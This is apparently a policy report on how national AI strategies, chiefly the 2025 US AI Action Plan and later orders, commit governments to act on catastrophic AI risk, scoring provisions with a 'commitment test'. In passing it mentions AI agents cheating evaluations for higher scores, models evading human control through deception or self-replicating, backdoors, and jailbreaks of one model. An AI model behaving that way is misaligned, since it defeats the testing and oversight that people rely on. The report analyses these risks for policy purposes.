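# What National AI Strategies Commit Governments to Do About Catastrophic Risk

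## What a national AI strategy is and how to tell a commitment from a hope

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence across the whole state. It usually sets out what the government wants from the technology, which ministries should act and where money may go. Some governments call theirs an action plan. Canada issued what is widely regarded as the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) found 95 published strategies among 205 UN member and non-member states by the end of 2025, with 30 more in progress. The strategies overlap most on economic competitiveness, support for research and the ethical use of AI. The gravest dangers of AI can get much less space. In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), the section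 on AI risk and safety takes up two pages near the end.

A ministry or the head of government's office normally writes a national AI strategy. The UK's came from a small unit called the Office for Artificial Intelligence, and a cabinet minister presented it to Parliament. In the United States, President Trump ordered his administration in January 2025 to produce an action plan, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The White House published the plan that July.

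By publishing a strategy, a government instructs its civil servants and shows companies and universities what it is likely to fund. The strategy creates no legal rights, so if ministers drop a promise, no court will make them keep it. The remedies are political, such as a hostile question in parliament, an auditor's report or bad press. *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the US plan as a policy roadmap whose actions are advisory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which tracks strategies around the world, warns that its data show "policy intent rather than actual progress".

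### From strategy to law, money and staff

A promise in a strategy generally doesn't change what an AI developer has to do until the government takes a further step, such as issuing an executive order, passing a statute, setting a budget, or staffing an institution. The sequence varies (the US plan itself began with an executive order), and a promise can fail at any step.

An executive order is a president's formal instruction to government agencies. It binds those agencies, but it can bind private companies only through powers that existing law gives the president. The next president can cancel it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Parliamentary systems have rough equivalents in cabinet decisions and ministerial directions,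 which are just as easy to reverse.

Statutes last longer, but a legislature has to find the time and votes to pass them. The UK's Labour Party pledged before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. It has repeatedly promised some form of AI legislation since taking office, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. But the government's legislative programme for 2026 contains no AI bill (SCL, *King’s Speech 2026*, 2026).

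Even a commitment with legal force may go unmet. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) searched the records of more than 200 federal agencies for evidence of compliance with one US statute and two executive orders on AI. It could publicly verify fewer than 40% of the requirements as implemented. Of the agencies examined, 88% had not produced the required plan identifying their regulatory powers over AI, and roughly half or more had not filed a list of the AI systems they use. Some agencies may have done the work without making it public. Still, these were fairly modest paperwork duties, and they had the force of law, which a strategy does not.

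Another sign of commitment is funding. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) finds the US record strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where the work depends on appropriations, construction, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. This is unsurprising, since an agency can write guidance with the staff it already has, whereas testing powerful AI systems takes specialists, machines and secure premises that need funding every year.

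The last step is to look at the institution responsible, which may also disappear. The UK's 2021 strategy made the Office for Artificial Intelligence responsible for delivery and gave an independent expert group, the AI Council, a part in holding the government to account. The council held its final meeting on 21 June 2023, according to the government's page *AI Council*, less than two years into a ten-year plan. The office was absorbed into a directorate of a larger department, according to its own page, *Office for Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers had partly acknowledged the problem in the strategy when they wrote that strategies are "a response to the moment in which they exist". Governments can also create institutions that their strategies did not include, as the UK did when it founded its AI testing institute in 2023.

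### Catastrophic risk and the tools for watching it

"Safety" in a strategy can cover many problems, from biased hiring software to deepfakes. Catastrophic risk is narrower and refers to the chance that AI causes or enables mass death, the collapse of vital systems such as power or payments, or a lasting loss of human control. One route is misuse, such as a group building a biological weapon with a model's help. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

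Lawmakers define catastrophic AI risk differently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with European rules. The current state bills set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. All of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The European Union's definition is wider and includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Two governments can therefore both truthfully claim to address "severe" AI risk and mean quite different things.

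The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now, so a rule that lists particular models or sets a fixed level of ability goes out of date quickly.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might ask the model to find and exploit a software flaw, or ask it questions whose answers would help someone make a pathogen, then score the results against those of human experts or earlier models. Pre-release testing is evaluation by a government or outside body before the developer offers the model to the public. A safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI, whatever its name. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which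 is part of the standards agency NIST. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) said that CAISI tests, among other things, models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and how easily attackers can hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. It also reported CAISI research on how agents cheat in evaluations to get higher scores, so reassuring results need careful interpretation.

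Safety institutes gained much of their early prominence from a series of international summits, which began with the AI Safety Summit in the UK in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. The next two did not have "safety" in their titles: the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. Over the same years, some governments increasingly used race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest with other countries that must be won. The White House used this framing in the title of its 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*.

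### Two meanings of "compute"

"Compute" means computing power, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS often means operations per second, which is a speed; regulation of training concerns the total.) Training is repetitive enough that anyone can estimate the total from a few facts. A common rule of thumb for today's language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text), and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can also estimate the total from the hardware. If a developer runs 10,000 chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the same training run takes about 104 days, which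 the auditor can compare with the data centre's records.

A law can set a training-compute threshold, a number of operations above which a model falls under special duties. Governments like this measure because a developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, and because it singles out the few companies that can afford such large training runs. Many US bills use one, as CSIS notes, often together with a test of cost or revenue; the EU sets its threshold lower and lets regulators designate smaller models directly. That power helps because training compute is not a very stable proxy for danger. Better methods produce the same ability with less training, and developers can raise performance by using more computing power when the model answers.

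Thresholds of this kind belong to compute oversight, meaning rules or monitoring that use chips, data centres or the size of training runs to track or limit AI development. In most strategies, "compute" refers instead to building more computing capacity. In 2021 the UK government promised to publish a review of the country's compute needs to support innovation, commercialisation and deployment. The US plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics can get access to it. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, offers governments a worksheet for assessing their own AI policy. All ten questions in its section on energy, connectivity and compute concern supply or access, such as subsidies, cloud services, graphics chips and regional sharing, and none covers whether the government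 knows who is training which AI systems.

Governments are spending on compute. The AI Index counted 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. But a long chapter on compute in a national strategy isn't evidence of oversight, since these documents mostly mention compute in plans to build more of it.

### The commitment test

National AI strategies contain both commitments and aspirational language. A commitment names a responsible body and a definite action, so an outsider can later check whether it was done. Aspirational language states a value, a concern or an intention that no later event could show to have been broken. Many sentences fall between the two, so a score is more useful than a yes or no. The commitment test scores each sentence from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five questions that has a clear answer.

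The first example is from the UK's 2021 strategy, in which the government wrote that it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This is the risk from an AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most tasks and whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The second example, from the 2025 US plan, is "Convene meetings at least twice per year under the auspices of CAISI". The meetings are for federal agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about building evaluations.

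| Question | UK, 2021: takes the risk seriously | US, 2025: convene meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | 0: "the government" at large | 1: CAISI |
| What do they do? | 0: an attitude, no action | 1: hold meetings on evaluations |
| By when? | 0 | 1: at least twice a year |
| With what money or legal power? | 0 | 0 |
| Who outside checks? | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **3** |

One of the American points is disputable because the sentence has no start date, and Stanford HAI found no implementation timeline for any task in the plan. But the sentence does give a frequency, so an outsider could count the meetings after a year, and that seems enough to earn the point. A stricter grader would give the sentence 2, which would still be the higher score.

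The promise of CAISI meetings also matters far less than the British sentence, which concerns what may be the largest danger in the British document. Even if CAISI held every meeting, no developer would have to submit a model for testing or change anything about it. The test measures only how definite a commitment is, so a government could score well by promising many small things.

Definite wording lets people argue afterwards about whether a government did what it said. In March 2026 NIST matched the American sentence about meetings to share practice in building evaluations to a series of public webinars. Another NIST laboratory, not CAISI, runs the series, and the March session, which had over 1,700 registrants, was about international AI standards. People can disagree about whether a webinar on standards counts as such a meeting, but they have facts to argue from. Nobody could have a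 similar dispute about whether the British government had taken something seriously in the relevant years.

Others ask similar questions of whole documents. The OECD worksheet includes one question on whether a strategy defines responsibilities, timelines and monitoring, and another on whether it has a multi-year budget line. CSET's tracker of the US plan sorts the provisions by responsible body and type of action. Scoring each sentence is slower, but it shows differences between sentences that a verdict on the whole document can miss. The 2021 strategy would do fairly well as a document because it had a delivery office, an outside council and a promise of published indicators, but its most alarming sentence scores zero. A few lines later, the government wrote that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI risks. That sentence earns a point for who and,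 on a generous reading of "coordinate", another for what. Counting the AI Council as an outside checker might bring it to 3.

Equal weights are crude, because a sentence backed by legal power but with no date scores the same as one with a date but no legal power, and most people would prefer the first. The score is best read alongside the answers that produced it.

### The ten governments

The comparison covers the United States, the United Kingdom, China, the European Union (counted as one government), Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, India and Singapore. Each meets at least one of three conditions: companies there build frontier models, the territory hosts large computing capacity, or the government runs a safety institute. The United States meets all three. China has frontier developers and, by the AI Index's count, 85 state-backed AI supercomputers, well ahead of any other region.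 India qualifies much more through its safety institute than through its computing capacity, since all of South Asia had two such supercomputers in 2025.

This selection of nine countries and one regional body leaves out 86 of Faveri and Bhasin's 95 national strategies, including the separate plans of EU members such as France and Germany. The Gulf states are missing, although OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project already extends to the United Arab Emirates. So are nearly all the emerging economies, which produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024. Most of these countries will use frontier models built elsewhere, and preparing for failures matters at least as much to them as to the countries that build the models. The selection probably also makes the general picture look better than it is, because governments that have set up a safety institute are more likely than most to have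 written something definite about catastrophic risk.

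## The United States: what the 2025 AI Action Plan says

Before the 2025 plan, the main federal document on the dangers of advanced AI was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It included a reporting duty that the plan doesn't repeat. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies to tell the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", and to report on that work (Federal Register, 2023). It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform tasks seriously dangerous to security or public health, even if the model had safeguards. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control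 through deception.

Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any testing the company had done on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of AI to influence events, and whether a model could replicate itself. The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

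Under the order's temporary thresholds, a model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the higher threshold, so the 400-billion-parameter example would have fallen below it. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their location and total power if the cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

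This reporting duty scores 4 on the commitment test. It had a responsible official, a definite action, a deadline and a statutory basis, and lacked only an outside checker, since the reports went to the government and not to the public. It required only reporting and gave the Commerce Department no power to halt a training run or a release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The order was the 59th of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), whose opening criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but gives no reason specific to AI. Three days later, a second order, in the Federal Register (2025), gave three presidential advisers 180 days to write an action plan for sustaining American "global AI dominance". It also directed them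 to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that goal.

### The safety provisions, passage by passage

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan makes about 90 recommendations, all advisory, in three parts covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The two sections most relevant to catastrophic risk, on testing frontier models and on biosecurity, come last.

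In the plan's section on testing, the White House accepted that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ...", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It first recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate frontier systems for these risks with other expert agencies and "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI would also test adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Agencies would recruit leading AI researchers and keep national security evaluations up to date. The White House justified this work partly on competitive grounds, arguing that because American companies lead in AI, the dangers in their models indicate what foreign adversaries will soon have.

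Developers can refuse testing because the plan calls for a "partnership". The recommendation also doesn't specify when to test, so CAISI could satisfy it by testing models already on sale rather than before release. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the commentator Zvi called the section excellent, then asked how the government would get to test models before release and what it would do if it found something. The plan doesn't address either question.

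The biosecurity section has firmer language. Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies or make it on their own machines. Careful suppliers screen each order by comparing the sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. The White House recommended requiring every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers and equipment with robust screening, and creating ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". That phrase is a criticism of Biden's order, under which research agencies were to make screening a condition of funding but could accept the supplier's own word as proof. Screening is useful whichever AI model helped to design the sequence, although the requirement would not cover private buyers without federal money.

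Trump's version is stricter about proof but vaguer about almost everything else. Biden gave the White House science office (OSTP) 180 days to write a screening framework and the funding agencies another 180 days to apply it. The 2025 text sets no date and names no responsible agency. Once written, a rule with real enforcement would be better than a paper assurance. But the commitment test measures how firmly a government has committed to act, rather than how well the rule would work, so Biden's weaker rule scores 4 and Trump's stronger one scores 2.

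A second biosecurity item would have OSTP convene DNA suppliers and officials to develop a way to share data about suspicious customers. This could help if a buyer splits a dangerous order between several companies so that none of them sees all of it.

The AI Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that their developers often cannot explain a particular output. It recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control (keeping a system within limits) and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to make it fail). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The stated purpose is to make AI dependable enough for defence and other work where lives are at stake. Detecting a model that was deceiving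 its operators would require much the same research, so the narrow purpose may not matter much. The plan also says that five government bodies and academic partners "should coordinate" a hackathon to test AI systems, but it does not name a lead.

The data-centre item concerns military and intelligence use. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would jointly create technical standards for facilities that can resist the most capable state attackers. The standards would apply where the government runs AI on secret data, but not necessarily where companies train frontier models. Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, urged the administration to make contractors use the secure sites for training and fine-tuning as well, because an attacker could also interfere at those stages. The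 plan separately recommends that agencies "collaborate" with leading developers to protect the companies' work from hackers and insiders.

The plan has a separate section on preparing for AI failures. NIST would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards and equipment of emergency response teams. The government would also revise the playbooks of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers, CAISI and others during an incident. Under another section, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre to share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure.

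These provisions all treat an AI failure as a kind of cyber incident. That makes sense for stolen data or a poisoned training set, but it may not be enough for an event that hits power, banking and hospitals on the same day. Christopher Covino of IAPS praised the section as a strong start but wanted better federal coordination for major AI incidents that affect several sectors. He suggested a coordination group modelled on the one the government uses for cyberattacks.

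The plan's measures on chip exports are the closest it comes to compute oversight. The White House recommended that the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council "explore" location verification, features that show whether an advanced chip is in a country where it shouldn't be. In one design, the chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip is. Commerce would also write new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and work with intelligence agencies to catch smuggling. These measures would help the government track where hardware goes, but not what anyone is training on it. The plan also sets no training-compute threshold to replace the one in Biden's order.

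### Verbs, dates and money

The table scores the main provisions. None has an outside checker, so 4 is the highest score any of them could reach.

| Provision | Verb | Lead | Deadline | Money or legal power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2023 order: report large training runs* | require | Commerce | 90 days | Defense Production Act | 4 |
| Test frontier models | evaluate | CAISI | none | none | 2 |
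| Screen DNA orders | require | none | none | condition of research funding | 2 |
| Share data on suspicious DNA buyers | convene | OSTP | none | none | 2 |
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | launch | DARPA | none | none | 2 |
| Standards for secure data centres | create | four bodies jointly | none | none | 2 |
| Revise incident playbooks | modify | CISA, by implication | none | none | 2 |
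| Share information on AI vulnerabilities | encourage | three bodies jointly | none | none | 1 |
| Verify the location of chips | explore | three bodies jointly | none | none | 1 |
| Control chipmaking components | develop | Commerce | none | export-control law | 3 |

"Explore" and "encourage" get no point for a definite action because almost any activity would satisfy them. A single meeting about location verification would count as exploring it. Onni Aarne of IAPS, who co-wrote an early report on the idea, was more hopeful and suggested that "explore" could already mean working with the chipmaker Nvidia to try the technique in high-risk countries. That is possible, but the Commerce Department could do much less and still meet the commitment as written.

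Only two of the plan's recommended actions begin with "Require". One concerns DNA screening, and the other would make federally funded researchers disclose certain datasets. One action begins with "Mandate", and it would have agencies give staff access to frontier language models wherever their work could benefit. The plan therefore uses its strongest verbs for government departments and recipients of government grants. The safety provisions that involve AI developers use "in partnership with" or "collaborate". Among the provisions in the table, only export controls would place binding duties on companies, and those duties concern who may buy the hardware.

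Only one recommended action includes a number for timing, which is that CAISI will convene meetings on evaluations at least twice a year. The President allowed 180 days for writing the plan, which gives agencies no date for carrying it out. Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed the plan, told reporters that the whole agenda could be finished within six months to a year, according to Built In's *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Is Here, And It's About What You'd Expect*. Outsiders can check progress against that estimate, although a remark to journalists is easier to forget than a printed deadline.

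The plan does not call for large federal appropriations, as Steidler pointed out in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan*, and several of the bodies it relies on were short of staff or funds. Frazier (2025) noted in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* that NIST had lost many staff and that the House of Representatives was proposing a 2.5% cut for the Commerce Department, which houses both NIST and CAISI. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan accused the administration of gutting the NSF while giving it sweeping new work. CAISI also had no statute establishing it, and IAPS researchers recalled that its survival had been in doubt until about six weeks before the plan was published.

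### What is absent from the text

The plan has no passage on loss of control, and it does not use the terms "catastrophic", "existential", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". In the introduction, the government promises to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and the research programme covers control systems. But the tests the plan assigns to CAISI for American models cover only national security threats, such as cyberattacks and weapons. The plan raises the possibility of malicious behaviour by adversaries' AI systems. In 2023, by contrast, the government's three examples of a dangerous ability included evasion of human control, and developers had to report any testing they had done for self-replication.

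The plan also places no safety duties on developers. They do not have to test a model, publish the results, report an accident or notify the government of a large training run. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. The one condition aimed at frontier developers is that federal agencies would buy language models only from companies whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The White House was evidently willing to use the government's buying power to influence how companies build their models. The plan could have made safety testing a condition of the same contracts, but it does not.

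The plan also contains no power to delay or stop a model's release. Its most relevant passage is about open models, which anyone can download and modify. There, the White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

State legislatures could fill some of these gaps, but the plan would discourage some of them from trying. The budget office would work with agencies to limit the AI-related funding that goes to states whose rules might make it less effective, but would not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law and AI, considered this much milder than a general ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had just rejected 99 to 1. He also found it hard to identify any significant AI-related funding that the government could withhold.

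### How people judged the plan in July 2025

Frazier, who spent the following days at AI gatherings around Congress, reported that the safety provisions had pleasantly surprised many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, partly because their expectations were low. The January order had made dominance the goal of policy, and Vice President Vance had attacked European AI regulation in Paris, so a section on testing models for weapons risks was more than they had hoped for.

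Bullock's list of ten promising features shows why the plan looked stronger on safety than its title suggested. The list includes frontier testing, interpretability, CAISI's work on standards, the science of evaluation, security for AI companies, incident response and export controls. Bullock argues mostly that a government needs staff and expertise before it can guard against anything, and that preparing for incidents makes the country more resilient without burdening developers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* likewise approved of handling risks through information sharing, oversight and research instead of sweeping regulation. Zvi thought the plan's proposals were far better than the rhetoric around them and suspected, though the text can't confirm it, that its drafters were preparing for artificial general intelligence without admitting it.

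In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the plan but found it too weak. It praised the work on interpretability and CAISI's testing, and said many of the recommendations reflected its own advice to the White House. It also wanted developers to report publicly on their safety tests and meet checkable standards for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic was asking for more regulation of companies like itself, though it already had a voluntary safety framework and would have had less to change than some rivals.

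Critics focused on the duties missing from the plan. Democrats in Congress, whom Zvi quotes, warned of a "wild west" in which companies could deploy models with no accountability while the federal government pressed states not to act. Axios reported that the plan essentially let industry move as fast as it wanted. *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, from the free-market think tank AEI, was broadly favorable but raised concern that the plan did not address machines that might outthink their creators and act against them.

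Some of the most specific criticism came from IAPS, whose researchers had also praised the plan warmly. Oscar Delaney observed that the plan provides for much closer monitoring of foreign AI projects than of American ones, although the most capable models may be those that American companies use internally before release. Delaney proposed a modest remedy, legal protection for whistleblowers. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien argued that the emphasis on beating China plays down the danger to both countries of AI operating outside any human's control. They suggested the two governments might agree to keep AI systems reasoning in ordinary human language, so that people can read how a model reached its answer. One plan cannot show whether strategies that describe AI as a race generally have weaker safety provisions.

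Supporters and critics largely agreed about what the plan said, but differed over how much a government gains from knowing about a danger when it has no power to act on that knowledge. Supporters have a reasonable case that testing has to come first, because a legislature can't sensibly regulate abilities that nobody can measure. But the plan's testing depends on each developer's consent, and a company with an alarming model may have the strongest reason to refuse. The plan deserved much of its praise for listing the right subjects, but its commitments were weak, and Bullock acknowledged that its value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did with it.

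President Trump signed the first three such orders the day the plan came out, and CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* matched them to the plan's contents. One sped up permits for data centres, another promoted exports of American AI and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme, and the third dealt with ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the security provisions would also get orders and, if not, what would make agencies with shrinking budgets carry them out. An order on frontier models followed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its oversight as voluntary, with no licensing of models.

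## The United States: what was done after the plan

The White House attached almost no dates to the 2025 plan, so outsiders had to choose for themselves when to check on it. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, did so after thirteen months, sorting 103 recommendations by what agencies had publicly done by 27 August 2026. (Its count is higher than the usual figure of about 90, presumably because it splits some items that others treat as one.)

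| Status at 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The reviewers credited only work they could confirm from public evidence, but they were lenient about results, counting a recommendation as completed once the administration had produced a public administrative output, whether or not anything changed afterwards. Most of the evidence consists of outputs such as guidance, requests for information, task forces and programme announcements. "Not publicly verifiable" covers both work that nobody has started and work that agencies keep secret, which is a real possibility for items about weapons and intelligence. They also gave every recommendation equal weight. Even so, seven completed items is well short of the estimate by Michael Kratsios, the President's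 science adviser, that the whole agenda could be finished within six months to a year.

### How the safety items fared

The government made the most progress on testing models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With the UK's AI Security Institute, it also published a preliminary assessment of how well Kimi K3 can carry out cyberattacks. The Wilson Center reasonably took several publications as a sign that CAISI had a working evaluation programme. Chinese companies built all three models, so the reports partly fulfil the plan's request for tests of adversaries' systems but provide no information about dangerous abilities in American frontier models. The Wilson Center's reviewers also found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. They suggested that the AI industry's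 confusion about the value of benchmarks could explain the lack of a record.

The government made much less progress on biosecurity. The plan called for enforced DNA screening rather than reliance on suppliers' own assurances. The reviewers found no government-wide replacement for the 2024 framework, under which recipients of federal life-science funding must use suppliers that attest to following screening, reporting, record-keeping and cybersecurity practices. So in August 2026 the government was still relying on the attestations that the White House had criticised in July 2025. The reviewers also found no sign that the White House science office (OSTP) had set up the planned scheme for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. They acknowledged that some work might not be public. But a screening rule for every federally funded laboratory could hardly be secret, since the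 laboratories would have to follow it.

President Biden's screening rule was weaker than President Trump's, but it named offices and set deadlines, and it is still in force. President Trump's rule did neither and has not appeared. This is only one case, but it suggests that definite wording matters even when the promise is modest.

The reviewers do not discuss the plan's emergency playbooks or DARPA's research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The research they describe is mostly about access and applications. For example, the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of programmable cloud laboratories, and its shared computing programme has supported more than 600 research teams. Some of those teams may study how to understand or control AI systems, but the published figures don't show how many.

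The plan calls for a data-centre security standard that would protect the government's most sensitive AI work from the best state-backed hackers. Work on secure data centres has produced two intermediate documents, but neither yet sets that standard. NIST issued an initial draft, SP 800-239, that analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told agencies to develop a roadmap for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies.

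### Chips, and an export control on a model

Export controls on chipmaking components were the plan's firmest safety item, because a named department already had the legal power to impose them. Yet in the Wilson Center's judgement, the administration had still not made major revisions to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment by late August 2026. The Commerce Department evidently had the authority to act but no deadline. The flow of chips may still have changed, because the department also decides licence applications and can approve more or fewer of them without rewriting the rules.

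The reviewers describe no requirement for chips to report their location, which the plan had only asked officials to "explore". None of the administration's later steps restored the Biden-era requirement to report large training runs, so the government has gained little new oversight of domestic compute.

The administration used export law in a way the plan had not mentioned. In March 2026, according to people involved in the discussions, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the company's new AI system, Mythos/Fable, was an "unstoppable weapon". Anthropic's partners later reported jailbreaking methods, which get a model to ignore its developer's safeguards. In June the administration responded with a temporary export control that limited non-US persons' access to the system.

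This episode complicates the usual description of US policy as purely voluntary. The plan had left decisions about releasing open models to developers, and the administration generally opposed licensing. But when officials became alarmed about a particular model, they found a legal power that could restrict its use. Export law is poorly suited to safety, though, because it distinguishes users by nationality, so it does nothing about a dangerous American user or a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems.

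### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defence against cyberattacks. For example, it gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which were real and get patches distributed in order of urgency. The order also directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate.

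Under the part on frontier models, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models carry out advanced cyber tasks. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a given model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

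Biden's order selected models by the amount of computing power used to train them. The new order uses measured ability, which is closer to what the government worries about. It would cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking and leave out a huge model that was not. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered, while a developer can calculate training compute in advance. Outsiders also can't check a secret threshold or notice if an agency changes it.

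A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. These partners would get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have a similar tool. The government could see a model quite early, because its access comes before the release to partners rather than to the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave three days of access would still comply.

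Developers don't have to take part in any of this. The final clause of the section on frontier models bars using the section to authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. If the NSA found a serious danger during its 30 days, it would have to either persuade the company to wait or look for a power in another law. The clause does not prevent Congress from creating a licence or affect export controls.

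An earlier draft, from May 2026, set the period at 90 days. The administration withdrew it over fears that the longer wait would endanger the US lead in AI. The scheme was voluntary for companies, and the change cut the government's possible testing time by two-thirds.

The instruction to build the benchmark scores 3 on the commitment test because it has named officials, a definite task and a date. It has no dedicated funding and no outside checker. Government access to models scores 0 because the order's wording, that developers "would be able to" provide it, permits access without committing anyone to it.

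The order is also narrower than the plan. In 2025 the White House wanted CAISI to evaluate models for weapons risks as well as cyber risks. The 2026 benchmark covers only cyber ability. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST. The order would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The benchmark may indirectly detect some loss-of-control risk, since an AI system that can break into computers is better placed to escape its operators, but it would not measure whether the system was inclined to try.

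Officials finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, and that firms working with open models did not know whether they could submit them or what submission would involve. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved". Even a voluntary scheme can affect competition in this way.

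Under the reported terms, developers would hold submitted models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and would limit their employees' access during the review. Fortune took this to mean that a company might have to restrict internal use of its newest model while the government examined it. That would partly address a criticism of the 2025 plan, that the most capable models may be the ones companies use privately before release. It would also give companies a reason not to submit models, since a developer could lose up to a month of its staff's work with a submitted model, and rivals that didn't submit theirs would face no such restriction.

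### The Joint Commitment

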